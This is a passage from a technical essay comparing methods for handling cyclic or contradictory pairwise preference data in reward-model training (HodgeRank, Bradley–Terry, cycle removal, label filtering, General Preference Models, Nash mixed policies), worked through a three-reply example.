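Least squares avoids searching through possible orders. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) developed HodgeRank in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*. The method splits the comparisons into a part consistent with a set of scores and a cyclic remainder.

Let Y(A, B) be the share of judgements in which A beat B, minus one half. This gives 0.40 for F over G, 0.10 for G over S and 0.05 for S over F. Let w(A, B) be the number of times the person judged the pair. HodgeRank chooses the scores s that minimise

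Σ w(A, B) × [s(A) − s(B) − Y(A, B)]²

where the sum runs over all the pairs that the person judged. If the person judged every pair equally often, each option's score is simply the sum of its margins divided by the number of options:

- s(F) = (0.40 − 0.05) / 3 ≈ 0.117
- s(G) = (−0.40 + 0.10) / 3 = −0.100
- s(S) = (−0.10 + 0.05) / 3 ≈ −0.017

The order is F, S, G.

| Comparison | Margin | Difference in scores | Cyclic remainder |
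|---|---|---|---|
| F over G | 0.40 | 0.217 | 0.183 |
| G over S | 0.10 | −0.083 | 0.183 |
| S over F | 0.05 | −0.133 | 0.183 |

The remainder is the same on all three arrows around the ring, so it favours no reply. The two negative differences mark the verdicts that HodgeRank overturned. Gentle beat Short but lost so heavily to Frank that its score fell below Short's.

Counting wins gives the same result. Frank won 27 of its 40 judgements, Short 19 and Gentle 14. Jiang and colleagues show that on complete and balanced data, HodgeRank reduces to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by their total wins. Unlike the Borda count, HodgeRank also works when many pairs are missing.

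The computation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of options, so ranking a hundred replies is quick. If the comparisons connect all the options, the scores are unique up to a constant added to all of them, so HodgeRank returns a single ranking, provided ties are allowed. niplav's version, which gives every arrow the same weight regardless of margin, scores all three replies at zero. A developer who insisted on a strict order would then have to choose how to break the tie, and there can again be n! ways to do so.

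HodgeRank has a safeguard that edit distance lacks. Jiang and colleagues use the size of the remainder to judge how reliable the ranking is. In their most consistent ranking of six films rated by Netflix customers, the remainder accounted for 30% of the squared margins, compared with 58% for the three replies. They also compare the remainder with the difference in scores for each pair, and distrust the pair's order if the remainder is larger. This test flagged the order of *Witness* and *October Sky* in the Netflix data. In the patient example, it flags both pairs that HodgeRank overturned and clears only F over G.

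In larger graphs, the remainder splits into loops of three options and longer loops that contain no such triangle. If the three-option loops make up most of the remainder, Jiang and colleagues suggest trusting the ranking on a coarse scale but not a fine one. For example, people may disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly all prefer the second group to the first. Separating the two kinds of loop can take far more computation than finding the scores, up to the ninth power of the number of options.

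### Fewest comparisons lost, or none lost needlessly

Under AGM theory, a repair should lose nothing needlessly. HodgeRank's order, F, S, G, does not meet this requirement because it drops both S over F and G over S, when dropping S over F alone would break the ring. Consolidation can never produce this order, whatever the entrenchment ordering.

HodgeRank can overturn a comparison even when there is no cycle. Suppose Frank had beaten Short 11 to 9 instead of losing by that score. The majorities would then form the consistent order Frank, Gentle, Short. But HodgeRank would give scores of 0.15 for Frank, −0.05 for Short and −0.10 for Gentle, which puts Short above Gentle. Frank and Gentle completely dominate Short here, so HodgeRank also fails to preserve complete domination. niplav proves that HodgeRank leaves consistent preferences unchanged and conjectures that it preserves complete domination,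 but both statements concern graphs without margins.

Edit distance never removes a comparison needlessly, because if an arrow could be restored without completing a ring, the set of removed arrows was not the smallest. AGM theory permits all of these repairs and others. In the example with no reply, it also permits keeping F over G and dropping both S over F and N over F, since restoring either one would complete a ring. A developer who ranked F over G highest would choose that repair, even though it loses two comparisons instead of one.

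Under edit distance, several weak comparisons can outvote a strong one, even with margins as weights. This cannot happen to F over G in an AGM-style repair that puts it at the top of the ranking. Suppose the developers had sampled nine nearly identical versions of Short, each with Short's results against the other two replies. Keeping F over G would mean overturning nine margins of 2, for a total of 18, so the repair would instead drop F over G, with its margin of 16, and send Gentle. HodgeRank needs only six versions of Short to put Gentle first. Yet the person preferred Frank to Gentle 18 times out of 20 and would not have changed their mind. This seems to me the most serious weakness of edit distance and HodgeRank for value models, because the number of similar drafts in a data set is little evidence of what anyone values.

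The two approaches are closer when the order being corrected is already consistent. Haret and Wallner consider a revision that accepts the new preference and, among the orders that fit it, picks those that reverse the fewest pairs of the old one. They show that this revision satisfies versions of six AGM postulates. Distance ranks all possible orders from nearest to furthest, and their theorem requires only a ranking of this kind that puts the old preferences first. A developer who minimises distance is therefore also using a ranking, but of whole orders instead of individual comparisons.

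When the old order is F, G, S and the correction puts S over F, that revision still leaves two orders tied as closest: S, F, G and G, S, F. The only preference they share is S over F, which also allows S, G, F. No list of preferences describes exactly the two closest orders, so the system cannot store the result in the same form as the preferences it started with. Haret and Wallner prove that every distance measure that meets four mild conditions has this problem.

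### Margins as evidence

Defenders of least squares can reply that margins are evidence too. Jiang and colleagues point out that a method that uses only the direction of each comparison cannot distinguish a five-star film beating a one-star film from a three-star film beating a two-star one. If the person's judgements all reflect a single quality, which the counts measure with some noise, then Frank's win over Gentle suggests that Gentle is far worse than Frank, while Short's narrow win suggests that Short is about as good as Frank. Together, these results may be better evidence about Gentle and Short than a 12–8 count, which could easily be chance, and in that case HodgeRank has corrected an error.

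An AGM theorist can also use margins, by ranking the comparisons by size of margin. But under such a ranking, the size of Gentle's loss to Frank does not count against Gentle in the comparison with Short. Whether it should count depends on why the person chose as they did. If they judged Gentle against Frank on candour and against Short on warmth, Gentle's lack of candour is not evidence about its warmth.

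Jiang and colleagues accept that cycles need not be noise. When the cyclic part is large, they see no reason to think the scores are more informative than the remainder. The defence therefore works best when the remainder is small, which it is not in the ring of three replies.

### When the options themselves change

niplav also extends both methods to cases where the options change because an agent discovers that its categories do not fit the world. In the example, the agent prefers land animals to air animals and air animals to water animals, and then starts thinking in terms of mammals, birds, fish and insects. A mapping gives the share of each old category that belongs to each new one. Land animals are half mammals and half insects. Air animals are 45% birds, 45% insects and 10% mammals, and water animals are 90% fish and 10% mammals.

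Each old preference carries over to the new categories in proportion to these shares:

t(X, Y) = Σ c(A, X) × c(B, Y) × w(A, B)

Here w(A, B) is the strength of the old preference for A over B, c(A, X) is the share of A that belongs to X, and the sum runs over all the old preferences. The preference for land over air animals has strength 1, so it puts mammals above birds with strength 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225. But the preference for air over water animals puts birds above mammals, because some water animals are mammals. The new preferences are inconsistent even though the old ones were consistent, so the agent has to repair the new ones with HodgeRank or edit distance.

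The method needs someone to supply the shares, and its results can depend on when the agent makes its repairs. In niplav's example, the categories change twice in a row. The agent ends up indifferent between the last two options if it applies HodgeRank only at the end, but slightly prefers one of them if it also applies HodgeRank after the first change.

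## How reward-model training settles contradictory comparisons

Few developers choose a repair method for their comparison data. Most train a reward model on all of it, including the contradictions, and the fitting procedure determines which judgements the scores follow. For the three replies, this procedure gives the order Frank, Short, Gentle, the same order as HodgeRank. Some engineers remove or relabel suspicious comparisons before training.

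### Why engineers treat cycles as noise

The engineers' case is that most cycles come from random error, and that models trained on cleaner data perform better.

In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu and colleagues support the claim about error with a simple model. It assumes that the candidate replies have a true order and that a judge gets each pair right with probability p, above one half, independently of the other pairs. Suppose a verdict wrongly places one reply above another that is d places better. Each reply between them in the true order forms a cycle of three with that verdict if the judge compares it correctly with both, which happens with probability p², so the wrong verdict lies on about (d−1)p² cycles. A correct verdict lies on a cycle only if the judge makes a mistake elsewhere, so with n replies it lies on at most about (n−2)p(1−p) cycles. For serious errors, where d is close to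 n, the ratio of the first count to the second is about p/(1−p), which is 4 when p is 0.8 and 9 when p is 0.9. Breaking the cycles by removing few comparisons should therefore remove mostly errors. In simulations with 8 to 12 replies, 85% of the comparisons their method removed were errors, compared with 20% of all comparisons.

The simulations assume a true order, so they can't show that cycles in real judges' comparisons are errors. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some cycles may be genuine, in which case their method may filter out valid judgements. Counting the cycles each comparison belongs to also doesn't help with Frank, Gentle and Short, because all three comparisons belong to the same cycle.

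Data from real judges give indirect support. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, had two judging models compare the answers of 20 language models. Prompts whose verdicts contained more short cycles tended to produce rankings further from a public leaderboard. *Close and Sort* (2026) reports cycles in 1,249 (35%) of 3,600 sets of verdicts from judging models. Only 103 sets still contained a cycle after simplification, which retained 84% of the squared preference strength in the cyclic sets. This is roughly what we would expect if most cycles were small irregularities in a largely consistent order.

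A judge that produces fewer cycles can be less accurate. Liu and colleagues tested one judging model with several prompts. The most accurate prompt picked the right reply 85.7% of the time and produced cycles in 6.7% of samples. The least accurate prompt was right 76.8% of the time and produced the fewest cycles, in 2.3% of samples. They explain that cautious prompts lead to more ties, which leave fewer verdicts to form cycles.

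### What Bradley–Terry does to the three replies

Training a Bradley–Terry model raises a reply's score if the reply won more comparisons than the model predicts, and lowers it if the reply won fewer. The scores settle when the two numbers agree for every reply A:

Σ w(A, B) × P(A beats B) = number of comparisons that A won

As before, w(A, B) counts the judgements of the pair, and the sum runs over all the other replies B. A higher score raises the predicted chance of winning against every opponent. If the person judged every pair equally often, the reply with more wins therefore has the higher score. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proves this and credits the theorem to Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024). With equal numbers of judgements per pair, Bradley–Terry ranks replies exactly as the Borda count does.

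With 27 wins for Frank, 19 for Short and 14 for Gentle, the fitted scores are about 0.49, −0.07 and −0.42, which imply these rates:

| Comparison | Share of judgements | Share under the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| F over G | 90% | 71% |
| G over S | 60% | 41% |
| S over F | 55% | 36% |

The model reproduces each reply's total number of wins, but its predicted win rate for every pair is off by 19 percentage points, and it reverses the majority preference in two of the three pairs.

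More data at the same rates would leave these scores unchanged, but collecting more on some pairs than on others can change their order. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes this point about the Condorcet paradox, where the fitted rewards depend on which comparisons the developer sampled. The table below shows the same effect for the three replies when the person's rates stay fixed and the number of judgements per pair varies.

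| Frank against Gentle | Gentle against Short | Short against Frank | Fitted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | F, S, G |
| 20 | 60 | 20 | F, G, S |
| 20 | 20 | 200 | S, F, G |
| 20 | 200 | 200 | G, S, F |

The last three rows show the three orders that consolidation allows. Sampling therefore acts as an entrenchment ordering, since the pairs that the developer samples most keep their majorities. That would be reasonable if people judged a pair more often because it mattered more to them, but in most data sets the counts depend on which replies a script happened to draw.

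### When training reverses a consistent preference

Like HodgeRank, Bradley–Terry can overturn a majority even when the majorities form no cycle. Suppose someone judges three options 20 times per pair. A beats B 11 times, A beats C 11 times, and B beats C all 20 times. The majorities give the order A, B, C. But B has 29 wins, A has 22 and C has 9, so the fitted order is B, A, C. The model gives B a 63% chance of beating A, although A won 55% of their comparisons.

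*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example with a group. Two of five people rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three to two. But across all the comparisons red has 7 wins, blue 6 and green 2, so a model trained on them would favour red.

Social choice theorists say that a method has pairwise majority consistency if it returns the majority ranking whenever the majority preferences form one. According to *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), the Borda count lacks this property but satisfies Pareto optimality, meaning it ranks A above B whenever every voter does. This guarantee assumes that each voter has a ranking, so it is of little use for a person whose own judgements form a cycle.

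*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that training does respect majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison. With one label per pair, there is no minority to fit. If the model can set each reply's score independently and the labels form no cycle, training can therefore keep moving the scores apart until they agree with every label. Large data sets often have just one label per pair, but a reward model also generalises across similar replies, so one network has to fit many labels that bear on the same question.

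### Removing cycles before training

Zhang, Yin and Wan (2024), in *ContraSolver*, were among the first to remove cycles from a language model's own judgements. The model compares its own replies to a prompt, and each arrow in the preference graph has a weight, the probability that the model assigns to that preference. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Connect all the replies with the heaviest arrows that form no loop, ignoring their direction.
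2. Go through the remaining arrows from lightest to heaviest. Mark an arrow as contradictory if it would complete a cycle with the arrows kept so far, and mark the other arrows in that cycle as training data.
3. Go through what remains from heaviest to lightest. Skip arrows that the kept ones already imply, and add the first arrow that doesn't follow from them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no arrows remain.

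In the ring, F over G and G over S have the largest majorities. If the weights followed those majorities, the algorithm would mark S over F as contradictory and train on the other two. This is close to Haret and Wallner's procedure, with comparisons ranked by the model's confidence.

Zhang and colleagues trained two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, on the selected comparisons. Llama-2-7B's share of safe responses on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 66% to 90%. Training on the same number of high-confidence comparisons, chosen without regard to cycles, raised it to 86%, so most of the gain did not depend on finding contradictions. The share of safety training prompts with contradictory preferences fell only from 13.3% to 10.4% for Llama-2-7B and from 30.6% to 18.9% for Vicuna-7B. Zhang and colleagues also say that their ranking assumes more confident preferences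 are more reliable, and that nobody has scientifically validated this assumption.

Later in 2024, Hu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, pooled several judges before removing cycles. They add up the preference graphs of three small models, then use a fast heuristic to find a feedback arc set (arrows whose removal breaks every cycle) with low total weight, and remove it. They rank each reply by how many others it can reach along the remaining arrows, and break ties alphabetically. They prove that this recovers the true order with high probability if there are enough judges and the judges make independent errors on fewer than half the pairs.

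Hu and colleagues had a larger model write ten answers to each question and used the method to choose the best. Across five benchmarks, the chosen answers scored 56.05 on average, compared with 54.87 when the method pooled the judges without removing cycles. When the larger model judged its own answers alone, removing cycles raised the average from 53.07 to 55.02. With ten answers per question, GPT-4o's verdicts contained a cycle for 64% of the coding problems in HumanEval and 38% of the problems in the MATH benchmark.

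*Voting with the Graph* applies cycle removal to reinforcement learning. For each training prompt, the language model writes several replies and a judging model compares every pair. The heuristic of Hu and colleagues then orders the replies. It moves replies with no losses to the front and replies with no wins to the back, and when neither kind is left, it takes the reply whose wins most exceed its losses. The method discards every verdict that contradicts this order. Each reply's reward is its wins minus its losses among the remaining verdicts.

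| Treatment of cycles | Score on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|
| Reverse the conflicting comparisons | 51.0 |
| Leave the cycles in | 51.6 |
| Remove comparisons at random | 51.6 |
| HodgeRank | 52.5 |
| Topological voting | 52.9 |

Liu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model five times with each method, and scores varied between runs by about one point. The 1.3-point gain over leaving the cycles in is about twice its standard error. The lead over HodgeRank and the loss from reversing comparisons are both well within the range of chance. Liu and colleagues nevertheless read the loss as confirmation that cycles come mostly from random uncertainty.

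Each of the three replies has one win and one loss, so they tie under the heuristic, and the result depends on which reply the program takes first. The order is F, G, S if it takes Frank first, and G, S, F if it takes Gentle first. The developer's script, which skips whichever comparison arrives last, has the same problem.

### Filtering labels and flipping them

Skywork AI, a Chinese company, cleaned its data without looking for cycles (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *Skywork-Reward-V2*). The team collected 40 million comparisons from public sources. Human annotators first labelled a small set under a strict protocol, using search engines and other tools. Language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. The team trained a reward model on these labels, looked for the kinds of pair it got wrong, and labelled more of those. After eight rounds they had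 about a million comparisons.

The team then used the reward model to sort the remaining comparisons. They kept each pair whose original label matched the model's ranking and had language models judge the others again. As a second check, they used a separate reward model trained only on human-verified labels. About 26 million comparisons remained.

An eight-billion-parameter reward model trained on the curated pairs averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model averaged 73.8. An experimental version that also trained on discarded pairs, with the chosen and rejected replies swapped, scored 88.6. Label quality mattered more than quantity. In an earlier version of the data, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial model. In a smaller test, filtering with language models alone added 0.1 points, while filtering with human annotators added 2.3.

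A reward model's scores cannot form a cycle, so the pairs that agree with them cannot either. Filtering by agreement therefore breaks cycles without anyone having to find them, except where the second round of judging restores a discarded pair. Suppose a filter ranked the three replies F, S, G, as Bradley–Terry does. It would keep the 35 of the person's 60 judgements that agree with this ranking and discard the other 25, including all 11 for S over F. If the developer then flipped the discarded labels, all 60 judgements would support a ranking that contradicts two of the person's three majorities.

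Other evidence suggests that flipping suspect labels is risky. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four data sets. One of the best used a vote of six public reward models to find suspect labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety data set, removing those labels raised the trained model's average reward from 6.3 to 8.5, but flipping them lowered it to 3.2. Yeh and Li also read 50 suspect comparisons from another data set and found that many had vague prompts that led to poor replies on both sides, which flipping the labels cannot fix. Removing labels sometimes hurt too. On one data set, removing those that GPT-4o disputed lowered the average reward from 6.5 to 5.7.

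The two results may be compatible, because Skywork flipped labels only where its human-guided checks supported the change. Yeh and Li point out that preference data have no ground truth, so their benchmark cannot measure how many of the removed labels were wrong. It measures the trained model's replies instead, partly with another reward model. A reward model gives each reply a single score, so it cannot detect the loss of a preference that no single score can express. Gains measured this way are therefore limited evidence that cycles are noise.

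### Methods from 2026

Huang and colleagues discard whole sets of verdicts instead of single comparisons. They took 80 questions in eight categories and had GPT-5.2 paraphrase each one four times. A judge then compared 20 models' answers to each version. For each category, they kept the 25 of 50 versions with the fewest cycles of three or four models and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to those. They measured the resulting ranking's distance from the leaderboard's, where 0 means identical and 1 means reversed. With GPT-5 as the judge, the filter reduced the average distance from 0.068 to 0.056. It helped in five of the eight categories, but in the humanities it increased the distance from 0.044 to 0.061. Questions in the humanities may have more cycles for good reasons, but they didn't test this.

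*Close and Sort* instead develops a new rule for ordering the options. Its advantage over other rules comes mostly from sets of verdicts that contain cycles. In sets without cycles, two older voting rules, Copeland and Schulze, matched the verdicts better.

Another approach is to weight the comparisons. *Who can we trust?* (2026) estimates how reliable each of several judging models is on each comparison. A developer could use these estimates as an entrenchment ordering, although they rank comparisons by how likely the judge is to be right, not by how much anyone cares about the result. *Beyond Pairs* (2026) trains a language model on a whole preference graph at once, including ties and pairs that nobody can rank. The graph must be acyclic, so any contradictions must be removed before training begins.

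### An audit against AGM conditions

Four conditions from AGM theory apply to all these methods. Vacuity suggests a repair should leave consistent comparisons alone. Relevance suggests it should remove a comparison only if that comparison helps produce a contradiction. Haret and Wallner's first postulate allows a new comparison only if it follows from those the system keeps. The fourth condition, drawn from the representation theorems, is that a developer should be able to say what determines the ranking of the comparisons.

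| Method | Leaves consistent data alone | Removes only comparisons on a cycle | Adds nothing unsupported | States what ranks the comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | No | No | No | No; margins and sampling decide |
| ContraSolver | Yes, but does not train on it | Yes | Yes | Yes, the model's confidence |
| Pooled judges | Yes | Not always | No | Partly, the judges' combined strength of preference |
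| Topological voting | Only without ties | Not always | No | No |
| Skywork | No | No | No, when it flips labels | Yes, agreement with human-guided labels |
| Filtering by cycle count | No | No | No | Only for whole sets of verdicts |

Pooled judges and topological voting use the same heuristic, which can discard a comparison that lies on no cycle. Suppose A is in one cycle, X is in a larger group of overlapping cycles where it has beaten many options, and A over X is the only comparison linking the two. The heuristic may put X first because it has the largest surplus of wins over losses, and it then has to discard A over X. Ranking the pooled judges' replies by how many other replies each one leads to also creates comparisons that no judge made, and the alphabetical tie-break creates more.

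Topological voting can reverse a comparison even after keeping it. Suppose the judge prefers A to B, prefers B to each of C, D and E, and calls every other pair a tie. These preferences form no cycle, so the method removes none of them. But A gets a reward of 1, from one win and no losses, while B gets a reward of 2, from three wins and one loss, so training favours B over A. This happens because the method treats a tie as no verdict and does not count the wins that transitivity implies, such as A over C. If the judge gives a verdict on every pair and the verdicts form no cycle, the rewards follow the judge's order.

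ContraSolver does best on these conditions, but the conditions apply only to the comparisons it selects, and models trained on those comparisons remained partly inconsistent. The audit also doesn't measure whether a method's ranking is good. Skywork fails three of the conditions, but it gives the most authority to labels that people checked carefully, a more defensible basis than a small model's confidence in its own judgments.

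### The statistical reply

A statistician can object that the audit misdescribes Bradley–Terry. The fitted model consists only of scores, which are always consistent. "A is better than B" was never part of the model, so fitting could not have removed it. Fitting treats A's 11 wins out of 20 against B as weak evidence, and weighs it against the evidence that B always beats C while A barely does. Like the defence of HodgeRank, this objection assumes that a single quality lies behind all the choices.

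This seems right as a description of the method, and it has some empirical support. Huang and colleagues tested whether fitted scores could predict verdicts left out of the fitting. With GPT-5 as the judge, the scores predicted these verdicts slightly better than each pair's raw win rate did, even without the filter. Combining evidence across pairs can therefore correct for chance.

But developers can test the assumption of a single quality. In the same study, two of the eight categories had warnings from at least two of four diagnostics that Bradley–Terry was the wrong model, and another two categories had one warning each. After filtering, no category had more than one warning. On one benchmark, a reward model that can also represent cycles scored 74.51%, against 73.53% for Bradley–Terry, according to *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026).

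The three replies fail the test too. If a Bradley–Terry model had generated the person's choices, a standard likelihood-ratio test would give a fit this poor only about twice in a thousand. The A, B, C example fits even worse. The replies' scores are therefore a poor summary of what this person chose, so the statistical defence doesn't justify the order F, S, G. The poor fit doesn't prove that the person's preferences are cyclic, because the true order might be F, G, S, with Frank and Short almost even.

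The statistician's point suggests that AGM theory would work better if developers decided what the evidence supports before recording any beliefs. Only the preference for F over G has a majority too large to be chance. A developer who recorded that comparison and left the other two open would have a consistent belief base. The chatbot could then rule out Gentle, and the developer would know to ask the person about Short.

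## The case for keeping cycles in the model

If the person who judged Frank, Gentle and Short had compared each pair 2,000 times instead of 20, with the same win rates, Short would lead Frank by 1,100 to 900. Chance would almost never produce that margin, so the cycle could not be dismissed as noise. AGM consolidation would still reverse one of the three comparisons, because it holds transitivity fixed.

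Some researchers would give up transitivity instead, because the person made the three comparisons, while theorists added the rule that makes them contradictory. Coniglio and colleagues use "the cost of consistency" to mean the information an agent loses by removing a contradiction. Defenders of cycles think that removing the contradiction here would lose too much information.

Dropping transitivity has a drawback too. Transitivity lets 99 comparisons between neighbours in the ranking settle the order of 100 replies, and without it the system needs another way to fill in the other 4,851 pairs.

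### How common majority cycles are

When no majority vote is tied, scores can match the verdicts if and only if the verdicts contain no cycle. Without a cycle, some reply beats all the others, so a developer can give it the highest score, set it aside and repeat with the rest.

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu and colleagues also work out how likely a cycle is. They assume that three or more labellers each rank all n replies strictly and independently. In the simplest version, every ranking is equally likely. In the more general version, the Luce model, each reply has a positive weight λ, and a labeller builds a ranking from the top by drawing replies one at a time, with chances proportional to the remaining weights. The weights must stay between two fixed positive bounds. In both versions, the chance of at least one cycle is at least

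1 − c₁ × exp(−c₂n)

for some positive constants c₁ and c₂. A count for the simplest version shows why the chance rises so fast. With three labellers and three replies, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, or about 6%. But 300 replies contain 100 separate trios, and the chance that none of those trios forms a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3%.

This is weaker support for keeping cycles than it looks. The cycle may involve only poor replies that nobody would send. Under the Luce model, a labeller ranks A above B with probability λ(A) / (λ(A) + λ(B)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with the logarithms of the weights as scores, so a reward model could fit the whole population perfectly. If the weights differ, the cycles are sampling noise from a small panel, and adding labellers for the same replies would eventually remove them.

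The Condorcet paradox is different because the population's majority preferences are themselves cyclic. The estimate that about 6% of possible populations have a cycle over three replies applies to such cases, but it assumes that every division of people among the six rankings is equally likely. Real opinions are probably less evenly spread.

### One person's cycle and a crowd's

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. Transitivity is at most a requirement on each person, and there is little reason to impose it on majorities. A developer who revised the majority preferences to remove such a cycle would overrule people who had made no mistake. It would be better to keep the cycle or to record who said what.

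The results on majority cycles assume that every individual has a ranking, so they cannot be used to defend a cycle within one person. Defending that kind of cycle requires showing that the person has good reason to prefer Frank to Gentle, Gentle to Short and Short to Frank.

Win rates offer a partial test of which kind of cycle a data set contains. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, any strict ranking agrees with at most two of those three preferences. So if every judgement follows some strict ranking, and the ranking does not depend on which pair the judge sees, the three win rates add up to at most 2. This holds for a crowd, and also for one person whose ranking changes from day to day. In the Condorcet paradox, each win rate is two thirds, so the sum is exactly 2.

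For the three replies, the sum is 0.90 + 0.60 + 0.55 = 2.05. With 20 judgements per pair, that is 41 judgements against a limit of 40, so chance could easily explain the excess. With 2,000 per pair, it would be 4,100 against a limit of 4,000, which would be much harder to explain by chance. That larger excess would suggest that the person's criterion depended on which pair they were shown.

### Scoring pairs instead of replies

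A network that reads two replies together and predicts the winner can represent any cycle, but ranking K replies this way takes roughly K² runs. The General Preference Model, first released in 2024, needs only K. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, give each reply a vector instead of a single number and compute a score for each pair from its two vectors. With two coordinates per vector, the score of A over B is

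s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

and it equals the logarithm of the odds that A beats B. Swapping A and B changes only the sign, a property that mathematicians call skew-symmetry. Larger versions add up the same expression over several pairs of coordinates and weight each pair according to the prompt.

Two coordinates per reply are enough to model the three replies. Let Frank be (1, 0), Gentle (0, 2.20) and Short (−0.18, −0.20). The scores are then 2.20 for Frank over Gentle, 0.40 for Gentle over Short and 0.20 for Short over Frank, which match the person's win rates of 90%, 60% and 55%. If we draw the vectors as arrows from a common centre, one reply beats another when the second arrow is less than half a turn anticlockwise from the first. Frank, Gentle and Short are spread around the full circle, so each can beat the next. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which all vectors share the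 same non-zero second coordinate. The arrows then all lie on one side of the centre, so no cycle can form.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model with enough coordinates can reproduce any set of pairwise probabilities. To test their General Preference Model on cycles, they used UltraFeedback, a data set that rates replies for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for trios in which A beat B on one criterion, B beat C on another and C beat A on a third, and used those results as the labels. On four data sets built this way, with 216 to 363 examples each, the General Preference Model predicted 100% of the labels and a Bradley–Terry model 50–63%. No ranking can match more than two thirds of the labels in a three-way cycle, so the best Bradley–Terry result is close to the maximum, although Zhang and colleagues compare the Bradley–Terry results to random guessing.

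The researchers produced these cycles by switching the criterion between comparisons; no person had expressed them. The labels did not record which criterion applied. If they had, each criterion would have given an ordinary ranking, and a reward model with one score per criterion could have represented all the comparisons. The experiment is good evidence that the model can represent a cycle, but it is no evidence that people's preferences contain cycles worth representing.

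A defender of cycles can argue that people choose between whole replies and have to weigh the criteria against each other. But fixed weights give each reply a single score, and ranking by a single score cannot produce a cycle. A cycle can arise only if the weights depend on which two replies the person is comparing. The defender therefore needs cases in which length deserves more weight in one comparison than in another, for reasons the person would stand by. A pair of equally long replies isn't enough to show this, because length hardly affects that choice even when the weights are fixed.

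### Separating a ranking from a cycle

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, a successor from May 2026, adds an ordinary reward score to the vectors:

s(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic part

In the underlying theory, r(A) is A's average score against all replies, and the cyclic part is what remains. HodgeRank splits preferences in the same way. Splitting the log odds of the three replies this way gives r(F) ≈ 0.67, r(S) ≈ −0.07 and r(G) ≈ −0.60.

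| Comparison | Log odds | Part due to the ranking | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| F over G | 2.20 | 1.26 | 0.93 |
| G over S | 0.41 | −0.53 | 0.93 |
| S over F | 0.20 | −0.73 | 0.93 |

HodgeRank sets the last column aside, whereas the hybrid model keeps it and so preserves all three of the person's verdicts.

The main reason for the split is that one reply may beat every member of a ring. A two-coordinate General Preference Model cannot represent this, because the ring's vectors surround the centre, and one reply can beat them all only if they lie within the same half-turn. Giving the winner a high reward score solves the problem. The paper also states that no fixed number of coordinates can guarantee room for such a winner, but its proof fixes in advance how the model stores the ring. The paper's own four-coordinate construction lets one reply beat a ring of any length, by storing the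 ring in one pair of coordinates and the winner's lead in the other. The reward score is therefore not necessary, though it may make such winners easier to learn.

The experiments on cycles again used UltraFeedback with switched criteria, but added a fourth reply that beat the other three. Both kinds of model learned to pick out the winner before they learned the cycle among those three, and the hybrid did so faster and ended up more accurate than a four-coordinate General Preference Model.

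On ordinary preference data the differences are small. Zhang and colleagues reported 82.3% on the RewardBench benchmark for their best two-billion-parameter model, against 74.9% for Bradley–Terry. When the 2026 team trained both kinds of model again, they got 81.0% and 79.8%, so most of the original lead probably came from a weak baseline. On the newer RewardBench 2, the hybrid scored 57.6%, the General Preference Model 56.4% and Bradley–Terry 55.9%. Most items on that benchmark have a correct answer among four replies, so preserving a genuine cycle cannot raise a model's score, and the gain may simply come from greater flexibility.

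The trained hybrid doesn't fully separate the ranking part from the cyclic part either. The cyclic part contains no ranking only if the vectors average to zero, and in one trained model they averaged (0.13, −0.51). A developer therefore can't use the size of the cyclic part to measure how cyclic someone's preferences are.

### Acting on a cycle

A chatbot whose model of human values keeps a cycle still has to choose a reply. It can use what game theory calls a mixed policy, which picks replies at random, with probabilities chosen so that no alternative beats the policy on average. Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, trains a language model towards such a policy.

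Let f, g and s be the chances of sending Frank, Gentle and Short. With HodgeRank's margins of 0.40 for F over G, 0.10 for G over S and 0.05 for S over F, the average margin of each reply against the mixture is:

- Frank: 0.40g − 0.05s
- Gentle: 0.10s − 0.40f
- Short: 0.05f − 0.10g

If any of these were positive, always sending that reply would beat the mixture. Setting all three to zero gives s = 8g and f = 2g. The chances must add up to 1, so g = 1/11, f = 2/11 and s = 8/11. The chatbot sends Frank about 18% of the time, Gentle 9% and Short 73%.

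Each reply's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. Short beats Frank and loses only to Gentle, and it gets the largest share because the person's strongest verdict is for Frank over Gentle.

| Policy | Share of judgements won against its worst opponent |
|---|---|
| Mixture | 50%, against any reply |
| Always Frank | 45%, against Short |
| Always Short | 40%, against Gentle |
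| Always Gentle | 10%, against Frank |

In the worst case, mixing gains five percentage points over always sending Frank. But the worst case requires an opponent who knows the policy and picks the reply that beats it, which a patient does not do. Against a reply drawn at random from the three, always sending Frank would win 62% of judgements and the mixture only 50%. Mixing therefore seems to me a poor choice for a chatbot that serves one person.

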